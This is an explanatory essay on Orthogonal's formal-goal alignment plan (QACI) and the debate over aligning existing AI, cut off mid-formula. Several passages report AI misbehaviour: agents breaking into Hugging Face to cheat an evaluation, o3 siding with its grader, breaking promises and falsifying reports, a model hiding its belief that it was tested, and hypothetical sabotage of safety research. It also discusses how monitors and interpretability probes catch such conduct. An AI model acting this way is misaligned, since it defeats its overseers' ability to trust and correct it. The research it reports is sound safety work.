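# Orthogonal's case for giving a powerful AI a formally specified goal

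## Orthogonal, its plan, and its view of timelines and doom

Orthogonal is a small Europe-based nonprofit that researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue aims that people would endorse. Tamsin Leake founded it in spring 2023. It focused on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task, and its central claim was that such a system could be safe only if its designers built it around a goal written entirely in mathematics. Much of the alignment field works on what its members call prosaic alignment, which means trying to make current kinds of AI systems, such as large language models, safe by training, testing and studying them. Orthogonal instead chose agent foundations, a theoretical branch of the field that studies what it means for a system to have a goal, make decisions, and reason about a world that contains the system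 itself.

### Founding, funding and present status

Leake announced the organisation on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI risk, in a post titled *Orthogonal: A new agent foundations alignment organization*. Leake already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on catastrophic risks, and reported that several researchers intended to join full time. Leake wrote that Orthogonal largely shared the view of AI risk held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and would take care not to publish anything that might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It hoped to hire theorists to look for "true names", mathematical definitions of ordinary concepts that stay accurate even when a powerful optimiser exploits every gap in them. If AI companies held back their own systems to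 "buy time" for alignment research, Orthogonal intended to do that research.

Orthogonal's largest known sum came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which runs grant rounds for Tallinn and other donors, listed $438,000 for Orthogonal from a parallel scheme called Lightspeed Grants and an advance "speculation grant" of $275,000. Under the fund's rules, the two add up to $713,000, and the advance replaced a further $55,000 that Lightspeed had recommended. Ashgro, a charity that hosts small projects, received the money on Orthogonal's behalf. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, lists only the replaced $55,000 for Orthogonal, which understates the group's funding by a factor of thirteen.

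Whether Orthogonal still operates is uncertain. In December 2024 the survey named Leake and Julia Persson as the people on its main project, estimated that it had between one and ten full-time staff, and listed one output for the year. This was *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, a technical post about the assumptions an AI starts from when it forms hypotheses about the world. It is the first post listed on Leake's LessWrong profile, which is under the name carado. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants runs to 2026 but includes Orthogonal in only one round, in the second half of 2023. The fund remained interested in the subject, recommending $203,000 in its 2026 round for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. Leake's profile on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, still reads "co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal", and Leake's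 donation page, *Orthogonal*, carries the founding text with no later news. None of this is conclusive, because a profile and a donation page can stay up after the work has stopped, and a small group can continue without one particular funder.

### The plan and the method behind it

On 5 May 2023, carado followed the announcement with a fuller account, *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*. The first part of the plan was to write a formal goal that would lead to good outcomes when pursued and left no human words for an AI to interpret. The leading candidate was QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). The second part was to design an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it in the sort of world people probably live in.

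Leake arrived at this plan by backchaining, the post's term for starting from an at least remotely plausible story of how the world avoids disaster and working back to the research required. Orthogonal's story ran roughly as follows. The world survives because the first AI powerful enough to decide the future has a good goal. For that to happen by more than luck, somebody must have chosen the goal. To choose it, they needed the two parts of the plan, a machine that accepts a goal from outside and a goal exact enough to give it.

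Leake favored the method because it saves researchers from years of confusion over the wrong questions, such as "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?" Commenters on LessWrong were divided. One liked backchaining as a general strategy. Another replied that these questions were the most interesting ones, because the world is already full of minds that want things, and studying them keeps a theory tied to reality. The second commenter has a point, and the method does not address it. Research derived from one story depends on every assumption in that story, and researchers who rule out studying existing minds lose one way of finding out that an assumption is false.

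### The kind of AI the plan assumes

Orthogonal's most important assumption was that dangerous AI would be a strong agent pursuing a coherent goal (SGCA), meaning an AI powerful enough to steer the world towards one consistent goal. Leake acknowledged in the theory of change that the AI of 2023 was not an SGCA, but expected one to emerge from ordinary progress on that technology, without anyone having worked out how to build one on purpose, and in a way that would let nobody choose its goal. Nearly all the goals it might end up with are bad for people. Alignment then means making sure that the first SGCA has a desirable goal.

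A commenter was "not at all convinced" that a generally capable system operating in the real world would take this form, and thought Leake had given too little reason for the assumption. Judging by the post alone, the complaint is fair. The post describes an SGCA and explains why one would be dangerous, but it barely explains why capable systems would converge on a single consistent goal rather than many loose and conflicting ones.

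The post offers an unusual explanation of why no SGCA exists yet. Leake wrote that people do not survive in the worlds where somebody built one without aligning it, and that the technology is neither impossible nor too confusing to build. One reader objected that this claim about parallel branches of the multiverse was unverifiable, and also unnecessary because plenty of respected people already expected powerful AI soon.

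An example with two equally likely hypotheses shows the argument's effect. On the first, an SGCA is easy enough to build that half of all worlds would have built a fatal one by now; on the second, it is so hard that none would have. If people could observe the outcome in every world, seeing no SGCA would move the odds from 1:1 to 1:2 against the first hypothesis. If only survivors can observe, they see no SGCA whichever hypothesis is true, and the odds stay at 1:1. Leake, commenting personally on the Alignment Forum, rejected both extremes, saying that people should learn something from still being here, but less than they would if they could survive a takeover and observe it. On that view, the argument weakens one piece of evidence that an SGCA is hard to build but gives no positive reason to think one is near.

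### Timelines, and what governments could do

Leake wrote in the founding announcement that Orthogonal expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines (months to years)". This is a forecast about Orthogonal's own research as much as about AI, and the announcement includes no date for the arrival of superintelligence.

Leake later gave a reason why a group might hurry without a date in mind. Replying to career advice that allowed five years of study before starting research, Leake pointed out that people confuse "probably within ten years" with "in about ten years". Leake gave the example of a half-life, in which half of all worlds are doomed within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.7% a year, and 29% of worlds are doomed before someone who studies for five years begins research. Leake meant the half-life as an illustration, not an estimate,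 and the conclusion depends on how the risk is spread over time. If the danger were concentrated in years nine and ten, almost no worlds would be doomed during the five years of study.

The obvious objection to a plan on this timescale is that inventing a new kind of AI takes too long. Leake's theory of change partly answers this by suggesting that existing AI systems could help with the design work, and that Orthogonal, once it had a design that would work, could ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help. Leake otherwise accepted the objection, which is why the odds given below are low.

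Orthogonal "greatly" favoured governance and coordination, the same post says, but thought time was too short for them to gain more than a few years. It also feared that they would backfire, because people and even governments that heard about the risks of AI might find the technology impressive and join the race to build it. In a comment made in a personal capacity, Leake applied the same reasoning to "warning shots", alarming incidents that fall short of catastrophe. A scary but impressive feat by an AI might persuade states and companies that they need one too, or that all is lost and they may as well enjoy the profits. This could outweigh any caution the feat inspired.

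Leake's other personal remarks are more favourable to attempts to slow AI down. Leake hoped that, because time was so short, convincing the current heads of the major AI companies might be enough to gain most of the time available. Leake also thought, while admitting to not being well informed, that giving money to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, did more good than investing it in the chipmaker Nvidia, even if the proceeds could be donated later. These remarks fit Orthogonal's timetable better than its official scepticism does, because the group expected its research to produce results in months to years, and "a few years at most" could be all the time it needed.

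People also disagreed about what governance is for. A commenter on the theory of change thought it reckless to release a superintelligent AI into anything like the present world, however good its design looked, because the designers might be mistaken about it. The commenter was concerned that the internet lets any system reach almost anywhere, that a few corporations hold enormous stores of data, and that no web of trust tracks where money goes. The commenter wanted infrastructure and incentives ready for a misaligned system, as a second line of defence. Orthogonal treated governance as a way to gain time for the one design that had to work, which leaves no second line of defence if that design fails.

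Forecasts have since moved towards Orthogonal's sense of urgency. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Counted from 2023, that is "years" rather than "months", but only a few. Orthogonal's expectation for its own research has held up less well, judging by the 2024 survey, which could list only one output.

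The record on governments is mixed. President Trump has accepted the idea of guardrails on AI provided they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. This is the racing attitude that Leake feared. Yet on 12 June 2026 the same administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare (October 2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on 1 July. Neither report supports Leake's more specific worry that warnings about the danger would draw governments in.

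### Doom and dignity

Leake wrote of the plan's prospects, "Yes, we still mostly die." Leake thought it would not save more than half of all worlds, and perhaps not even more than a tenth, and wrote, "I merely believe it saves most of the worlds that are saved." A "world" here is one way the future might go, so a plan that saves 6% of worlds has a 6% chance of saving ours. Leake gave no calculation for these figures, and they are best read as a statement of outlook.

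The post adds that Orthogonal would at least "have produced dignity". The word comes from Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2022 that people who think survival unlikely should judge a project by how much it raises the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and with logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. If the odds are 1 to 99, a project that doubles them to 2 to 99 adds one bit and raises the probability of survival from 1% to just under 2%. Starting from even odds, one bit would raise the probability from 50% to 67%.

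The measure ranks two certain outcomes the same way probability does, because log odds rise whenever the probability does, but it changes how large an improvement looks. Someone who counts percentage points may see little reason to work on a problem that will probably end in disaster anyway, whereas on Yudkowsky's scale, doubling odds of 1 to 99 counts as much as doubling even odds.

In these terms, Leake's claim was bold. If Orthogonal's plan accounts for most of the worlds that survive, it more than doubles both the probability and the odds of survival, a gain of over one bit from a single small organisation. A rise from 4% to 10%, for instance, is worth about 1.4 bits. Although the absolute probability is low, the claim requires all other approaches combined to save fewer worlds than this one does. The commenter who wanted a second line of defence believed nearly the reverse, that a combination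 of existing approaches could already work, given the right incentives, with no fundamental breakthrough.

One can support Orthogonal without accepting Leake's estimate. A commenter on the founding announcement at first dismissed the organization, guessing that its outlook was too close to MIRI's and that it would stall for similar reasons. After reading more, the commenter still gave it "a pretty low chance of making a difference" but found enough unique ideas in its work to make it worth pursuing, and donated $15,000.

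## The case against aligning existing AI systems

Orthogonal wanted to design a new kind of AI because Leake thought that nobody could make the existing kind safe. Leake gave the reasons in the theory of change of May 2023, writing for the organisation. They form an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI systems of 2023 are not strong agents pursuing a coherent goal (SGCAs).
2. Straightforward progress on the same technology will produce an SGCA whose goal nobody chose, and this leads to extinction.
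3. It was a mistake from the start to build an AI to which the notion of a goal barely applies, and then try to align it.
4. If a current system were powerful enough to save the world once aligned, it would have killed everyone before anyone aligned it.
5. People must therefore design a new system that pursues a goal they choose, and must plan for that goal from the beginning.

The description of current systems was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, recounts how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, in July 2026 to look for a way to get away with cheating on an evaluation. The agents acted strategically in pursuit of an aim, though cheating on a test is much less than steering the world.

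Language models illustrate Leake's complaint about goals. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to give helpful and harmless answers. If the model has no stable goal, the further training may change its answers without creating anything that would govern a much stronger successor. Yet a system without a goal can still behave well, which may be enough if it only answers questions. Leake's point is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that today's alignment work will carry over to an SGCA than to think it fails on today's systems.

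The claim that a world-saving AI would already have killed everyone depends on Leake's assumption that developers would try to correct the AI's aims only after it became powerful, when it would be too late. A commenter answered "Both" to Leake's slogan, "You do not align AI; you build aligned AI", and argued that developers already begin aligning models early in training and should continue while people are using them.

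Leake also assumed that any AI able to save the world could destroy it. But an AI might help end the danger through research or advice without being powerful enough to overcome its makers. Another commenter wanted developers to raise a system's capabilities gradually and stop at the lowest level that ends the period of acute risk. Leake believed that an AI could save the world only by leaving human control and improving itself enormously, and anyone who shares that belief has more reason to accept the assumption.

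### What people can learn from having survived

Leake explained the absence of SGCAs by saying that nobody survives in the worlds that built one. The reader who objected to this explanation also doubted that there was anything to explain, arguing that nothing in the history of technology should make people wonder why they are still alive.

Changing the earlier example shows how strong this doubt is. Suppose that, if an SGCA were easy to build, only 5% of worlds, rather than half, would have built a fatal one by now. Someone who could observe the outcome even after a catastrophe would then, on seeing no SGCA, lower the odds that one is easy to build only from 1:1 to 0.95:1. Since the absence of an SGCA is such weak evidence even for this observer, discounting it for survivorship changes the odds very little.

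Survivors can also learn from events that do not kill them. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of surviving worlds would have seen a serious near miss if SGCAs were easy to build, and 5% if they were hard. Starting from even odds, seeing no near miss changes the odds of "easy" to 0.60:0.95, or a 39% chance, while seeing one changes them to 8:1, or 89%. Leake's selection effect does not distort this update, because the 40% and 5% figures both count only surviving worlds. People therefore learn little about where AI progress leads from the fact that they are alive, and more from studying the systems they have built.

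### Choosing which version of the problem to work on

In a personal post, Leake took up a different reason for working on existing systems. Some people suspect that alignment is very hard but choose to act as if it were easy, since they expect to be doomed otherwise. Leake called the problem "hard" if MIRI's traditional picture is right and strong AI agents will by default pursue things people do not care about, destroying everything of value on the way. It is "easy" if some part of that picture is wrong, so that survival takes less work or is the likely outcome anyway. Leake proposed comparing two products:

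p(hard) × value achievable if hard, against p(easy) × value achievable if easy.

Leake gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose one project would add 2 percentage points to the chance of survival if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy, while a second would add 5 points if alignment is easy and nothing if it is hard. The first project is the better choice only if the probability that alignment is hard exceeds 5/(5 + 2), or about 71%.

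Leake's comparison leaves out work that would help whether alignment is hard or easy. Suppose a third project adds 1 percentage point if alignment is hard and 3 if it is easy. The table shows the expected gain from each project, in percentage points.

| p(hard) | Helps only if hard | Helps only if easy | Helps either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

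With these figures, the mixed project is the best choice whenever p(hard) lies between 67% and 75%.

Leake wrote only that p(hard) was "big enough" and the plan "workable enough" to justify continuing. The plan's workability matters as much as p(hard). If the hard-case project added 0.2 points instead of 2, p(hard) would have to exceed 96% for that project to beat the easy-case one. But the easy-case project might add only half a point if an easy problem would probably turn out well anyway, or if many people were already working on it. The threshold would then fall to 20%, assuming the hard-case project still added 2 points.

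Leake also warned against "taking refuge in falsehood". This is good advice for people who let the bet change their beliefs, but it does not apply to a researcher who thinks alignment is probably hard and still finds, after doing the multiplication, that the easy case has the larger product.

### Existing AI as a research tool

The theory of change summed up Leake's view of current AI as "AI applies to alignment, not alignment to AI". On this view, researchers should use existing systems to help design the new one rather than try to make the existing systems safe.

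This idea looks more practical than it did in 2023. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis, djbinder (December 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Orthogonal's programme was largely mathematical, so it should benefit. But much of its difficulty lay in finding definitions that capture what people mean, and a proof cannot settle whether a definition does so.

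How far researchers can trust an AI's help also depends on the task. A computer can check a formal proof regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote it. No comparable check exists for a proposed definition of a good outcome, so researchers who asked an AI for one would need either some confidence in its aims or enough understanding to judge the definition themselves. Leake's plan may therefore require some prosaic alignment to succeed first, at least if it uses AI for more than proofs.

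### Correcting mistakes along the way

In November 2025 an alignment researcher at Anthropic published an essay on why alignment might still be hard, and commenters debated it at length. The researcher considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but worried about later ones. A critic thought the problem was much easier than the essay suggested, because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls.

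The critic disputes Leake's order of events. New models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next, so the critic did not expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Each aligned model can help supervise the next, which is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training. Developers can therefore establish good behaviour before the new model becomes dangerous.

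The critic cited an experiment in which people with AI assistance successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. Another commenter objected that people and AI systems still have complementary skills, and that a person may add very little once AI is better at practically everything. The experiment supports supervision across today's capability gaps, and the critic accepted that such supervision could stop working.

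The Anthropic researcher agreed that this chain of supervision was the main hope, but saw a way it could fail. If developers use a misaligned model to design its successor, the model could sabotage their safety research and give the successor its own aims, even if it couldn't seize power itself. The researcher also thought that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between successive models would widen. A third participant objected that this depends on the unit. The length of tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially, but its logarithm grows linearly, and scores based on head-to-head comparisons between models also rise roughly linearly. Nobody in the exchange had a measure of how much harder each new model is to supervise, which matters most here.

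They also disagreed about what kind of AI to expect. The critic said that today's AI resembles a multitude of people more than a ruthless optimiser, and counted this against the older, more pessimistic theories. A reader of Orthogonal's plan had already doubted that an SGCA is a viable form for a capable system, and the critic's point strengthens that doubt. The Anthropic researcher partly agreed, lowering the estimated chance that training on text prediction alone would create a coherent misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%.

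The researcher was most concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If developers train a model to run a business profitably over a long period, they reward it for acquiring resources, gaining influence and keeping itself going. This route from ordinary progress to an SGCA is more specific than any in Leake's post. As of November 2025, however, developers had done little such training, and the researcher put the chance of catastrophe below 50% for each scenario in the essay. Leake's second premise, that simply carrying on leads to extinction, is a much stronger claim.

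### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, scores what a model does. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which is called reward-seeking. Both kinds of model act the same way when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

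The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If *R*₁ is the rate at which the first copy uses the style and *R*₂ is the rate for the second, the measure is

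Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The two authorities must conflict because, in early trials that described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They tested three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, with the grader on one side and users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU laws on the other. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, was stronger in the latest version than in the earliest, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that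 the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Reversing the preferences therefore changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and roughly 70 in the late one. A separate test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one later.

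The method passed most of its checks. The researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one users and one leadership. The method usually identified the right target, though the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tried it on a model whose training by Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had taught it to tamper with its tests. On one coding choice, that model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

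These results support part of Leake's second premise, since ordinary training gave o3 a tendency that its developers had not chosen, and more training strengthened that tendency. The results also make it less likely that developers can correct every fault as it appears. Developers would normally add training examples that expose the fault, but a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score as well as an aligned one, so there will be nothing to penalise.

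But a model that tries to please its grader in short programming tasks is not an SGCA, and the evidence comes from a single training run. The study also counts against Leake's view that the notion of a goal barely applies to such systems, because researchers could measure what the model's behaviour was tracking. They found the problem by studying saved versions of the model, which is how supporters of the iterative approach expect developers to learn.

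### Looking inside the models

The case for prosaic alignment would be stronger if developers could inspect a model's aims directly. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside models, but the leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining everything. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

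The November 2025 critic had counted on other AI systems to inspect a model's written reasoning. One of Lindsey's reasons is a problem for that plan, because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

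Tools that read a model's internal activity could make up for some of this loss. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

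Taking a narrower approach, Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, and built probes that detect the signal in real time. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

These tools can detect some bad behaviour, but they don't give developers a way to choose a model's goal. They make it more plausible that developers can catch and correct faults in systems like today's. However, they do little to address Leake's worry about a future SGCA, whose designers would need to know what it would do with far more power than it had when they examined it. A fuller understanding of neural networks might help with that, and some researchers still pursue it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*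 points to progress in finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular task) that still describe the network's workings accurately.

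## Why the goal should be mathematical, and what success required

Leake had another reason for not building a goal out of an AI's own concepts, one that would apply even with better interpretability tools. Suppose researchers found the exact part of a model that represents human welfare and made the AI maximise that. The concept is part of the model's current picture of the world, which will change as the AI learns and redesigns itself. After a large enough change, the goal may no longer refer to what its designers meant. Leake called this an ontology break, and cited it in the theory of change as the reason for writing the goal entirely in mathematics.

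### Diamonds and strings of data

For example, the designers of an AI with the goal "maximise diamonds" might define a diamond as a lattice of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. If the AI then adopts a deeper theory of physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to decide which patterns in the new theory count as carbon. Several translations could cover the same ordinary diamonds but differ on exotic forms of matter. The AI will make whatever scores highest under the translation it adopts, and people might not recognise the result as diamond.

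An Orthogonal researcher, answering comments on the theory of change, said that maximising diamonds is a harder problem than alignment and a mistake to aim at. Orthogonal wanted the AI's goal to refer to a particular string of data instead. A gigabyte of random data contains eight billion bits, so the chance that another random string of that length matches it is one in 2 to the power of eight billion. Whether two strings match is a mathematical fact that doesn't depend on what the computers storing them are made of. The AI must still work out how physical objects encode the string, so a change in its understanding of physics could cause trouble, but the string would stay the same.

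Some ordinary concepts may be sturdier than Leake's argument suggests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept is certain to have a translation into another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two observables have in common, so that once its value Λ is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other:

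P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).

Under these conditions, the first agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of the second agent's if and only if someone could work out Λ from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be worked out from either of two distant chunks, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give no further information about the other. Any variable that explains what the chunks share must therefore include the temperature.

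Much of the concept "diamond" might pass this test, since any piece of a crystal reveals the lattice, but nobody has shown that "a good life" does. The approximate version of the theorem also limits only the average error across situations both agents expect, and a powerful maximiser would create situations that neither thought likely. The result is therefore good evidence that concepts can survive a change of theory, but weaker evidence that they can survive a superintelligence optimising for them.

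Another objection is that an advanced AI would understand what people meant, so it would not need a mathematical goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a model what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it would try to save lives without causing unnecessary harm, although the stated aim contained no such limit. This counts against the old picture of an AI that takes every instruction literally. But an AI can understand an intention without adopting it. Late versions of o3 could tell what OpenAI's leadership wanted and still sided with the grader. The paper also accepts that training can instil unintended goals without anyone noticing.

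A commenter on the theory of change objected that mathematics is also part of an AI's ontology and could drift, since people still disagree about its foundations. Those disagreements rarely affect what a given program outputs, so a goal defined by a computation should survive such drift much better than one defined by the word "diamond".

### The oracle test and eventual alignment

The theory of change proposed testing a formal goal by asking what would happen if it were given to an oracle with unlimited computation, able to answer any mathematical question. The goal passes if the oracle would take desirable actions. "Maximise the reading on this sensor" fails because the oracle would seize the sensor. The test separates whether the goal is right from whether a real AI pursues it well enough, two problems that are easily confused. Nobody can run the test, and because "desirable" has no formal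 definition, nobody can prove whether a goal passes.

Leake had introduced a related property, eventual alignment, in a personal post before founding Orthogonal. Let *c* stand for an AI's capability and *c*₀ for its capability at launch. A goal is eventually aligned if

there is a level *c*\* such that pursuing the goal has good results at every *c* > *c*\*.

Continuous alignment requires good results at every *c* ≥ *c*₀. The difference matters if *c*₀ lies below *c*\*, because the AI could do something irreversible before its capability reaches *c*\*. Passing the oracle test does not guarantee even eventual alignment, because a goal could have good results with unlimited computation, which is what the test concerns, and bad ones at every finite level. Leake's argument also depends on real AI systems' actions becoming good enough at some finite capability and staying good enough as capability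 grows.

Leake valued eventual alignment because it seemed to survive what Nate Soares of MIRI called the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that an AI's capabilities would at some point start to generalise widely, but that the good behaviour observed before then would not. Leake replied that whether maximising a formal goal has good results does not depend, in the limit, on what is doing the maximising, so it would not matter if an AI replaced every part of itself. An AI that truly pursued the goal would also aim for its successors to keep it.

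This reasoning covers the goal itself, but not whether the AI will keep pursuing it. If self-improvement led the AI to maximise a different function, the original would still be eventually aligned, but nothing would be pursuing it. Researchers also disagree about the danger of a sharp left turn. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the case that capabilities generalise further than alignment and the case for the reverse, and traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic. Leake's plan assumes very little supervision, so it is among the cases where a sharp left turn is most worrying.

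In another personal post, Leake examined the gap between launch and *c*\* by asking in what order an AI would pass certain thresholds. Leake's example was PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for an AI that serves the values of the human who came before it. If the AI understands what PreDCA entails well before it can escape, its makers may be able to see how the goal works out and adjust it. If it can destroy the Earth before it understands PreDCA, it may later conclude "oops i destroyed everything" and pursue what remains of the goal after losing most of the evidence about it. Leake guessed that people, given a reasonable description of PreDCA, could have understood it before they were able to destroy the world. That is mildly encouraging, though an AI might gain the two abilities in the opposite order.

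### QACI as an example

Leake's story about a user called Cindy illustrates QACI. Before the AI starts, Cindy's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and Cindy records a second block of data, called the answer. These blocks mark a particular person and stretch of time. The AI's goal refers to what the answer would have been if the question had instead contained the text "what should the utility function be?" A utility function assigns a score to each possible outcome, and the AI must maximise the function Cindy would have returned.

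Cindy can work on ethics over many intervals, because the answer may be a mathematical expression that calls for another interval, in which Cindy reads the notes from the last one and continues. Repeating this gives a very long process of reflection, carried out entirely by counterfactual versions of one person. The interval lies in the AI's past, so the AI cannot bribe or deceive Cindy into giving an easier answer.

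### What had to go right

Leake listed the unsolved problems in a personal post, and later work at Orthogonal added to them. The plan needed five things to succeed:

1. The goal had to be correct, so that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing it would bring about good outcomes.
2. The AI had to maximise that goal, rather than fall under the control of some component with other aims. Leake expected an exact, fully general goal to make this easier than usual.
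3. Something had to bridge the gap from launch to *c*\*, so that the AI did not destroy what people value before realising that it shouldn't.
4. The mathematics had to locate the right data in the right universe.
5. The first system had to design a successor robust enough to act in the world for a very long time.

Orthogonal did its most detailed work on locating the data. Leake and Persson treat possible universes as computations and search for pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. The first takes a state of the world, ω, and splits it into the recorded string *b* and everything else, τ. The second builds a world from τ and any string of the same length. Replacing *b* with another string *b*′ produces the counterfactual world, from which *f* must be able to recover the new string:

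*f*(ω) = (*b*, τ) and *f*(*g*(*b*′, τ)) = (*b*′, τ).

Leake and Persson give simpler programs more weight, to discourage programs that contain the gigabyte itself instead of finding it in the world. If each extra bit of length halves the weight, a program that contains eight billion random bits gets almost no weight compared with one that specifies the gigabyte's location. They also favour programs that run quickly and counterfactual worlds whose pasts resemble the real past.

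Several essential parts of the scheme are still assumptions. To distinguish genuine answers from accidental matches, the scheme attaches a signature to each answer. People must be able to compute the signature easily, but computing it must be impractical for the AI, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". Leake and Persson suggest using a quantum computer for the signature and restricting the AI to classical ones. They also assume the AI exists, as a program that takes a scoring function and returns an action it expects to score highly. Leake's list of problems leaves open which formal language the goal should use and how precisely its model of physics must capture our universe.

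For the last requirement, Leake proposed a "one-shot AI" that returns a single action, such as a command for a computer to run, and then halts. This avoids having to specify how the AI should learn from the effects of its actions. Leake expected the command to build and launch a better AI, which would steer the world. Until then, the first system would need very strict containment. Its goal would be a mathematical problem that gave it no reason to care about the world, and Leake acknowledged that the system would kill everyone to get more computing power if it could.

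A reader of the Cindy story asked why the successor would be careful while it was still working out its utility function. Leake answered that the successor could guess that the function strongly penalized damage. Another commenter had the opposite worry, that an AI so uncertain about its goal might do nothing forever. Leake's answer to the first reader is plausible for an AI that already understands people fairly well, but it doesn't show that the AI will understand them before it becomes dangerous, a problem the plan was supposed to solve.

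### Objections to the goal itself

Some commenters doubted that morality could be a formula. One said that their own moral judgement depended on recognising fuzzy features, and that they would not trust any formula to replace it. A good reply is that QACI's designers do not have to write the formula. They only have to identify a person who can think about it for as long as necessary. *ai alignment at which abstraction level* draws on experience with formally verifying software to warn against putting humans at the centre of an alignment specification. QACI partly avoids this problem because it does not define what a human is.

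The reply still assumes that reflection would end in something worth maximising. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), translating implicit preferences into an explicit function is an unsolved problem, and even one individual rarely has a coherent utility function. Cindy might construct one after long thought, or might find that every candidate leaves out something important, and using mathematical notation does not make that second outcome less likely.

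There is also the amount of information a safe goal must contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied an AI that maximises a fixed score for outcomes and knows its environment well. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*†, set no higher than what people could expect from an AI that acted at random. To stay above the threshold, the score must carry at least roughly

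*V*† × (bits needed to identify a safe outcome) ÷ (chance that a given outcome is attainable)

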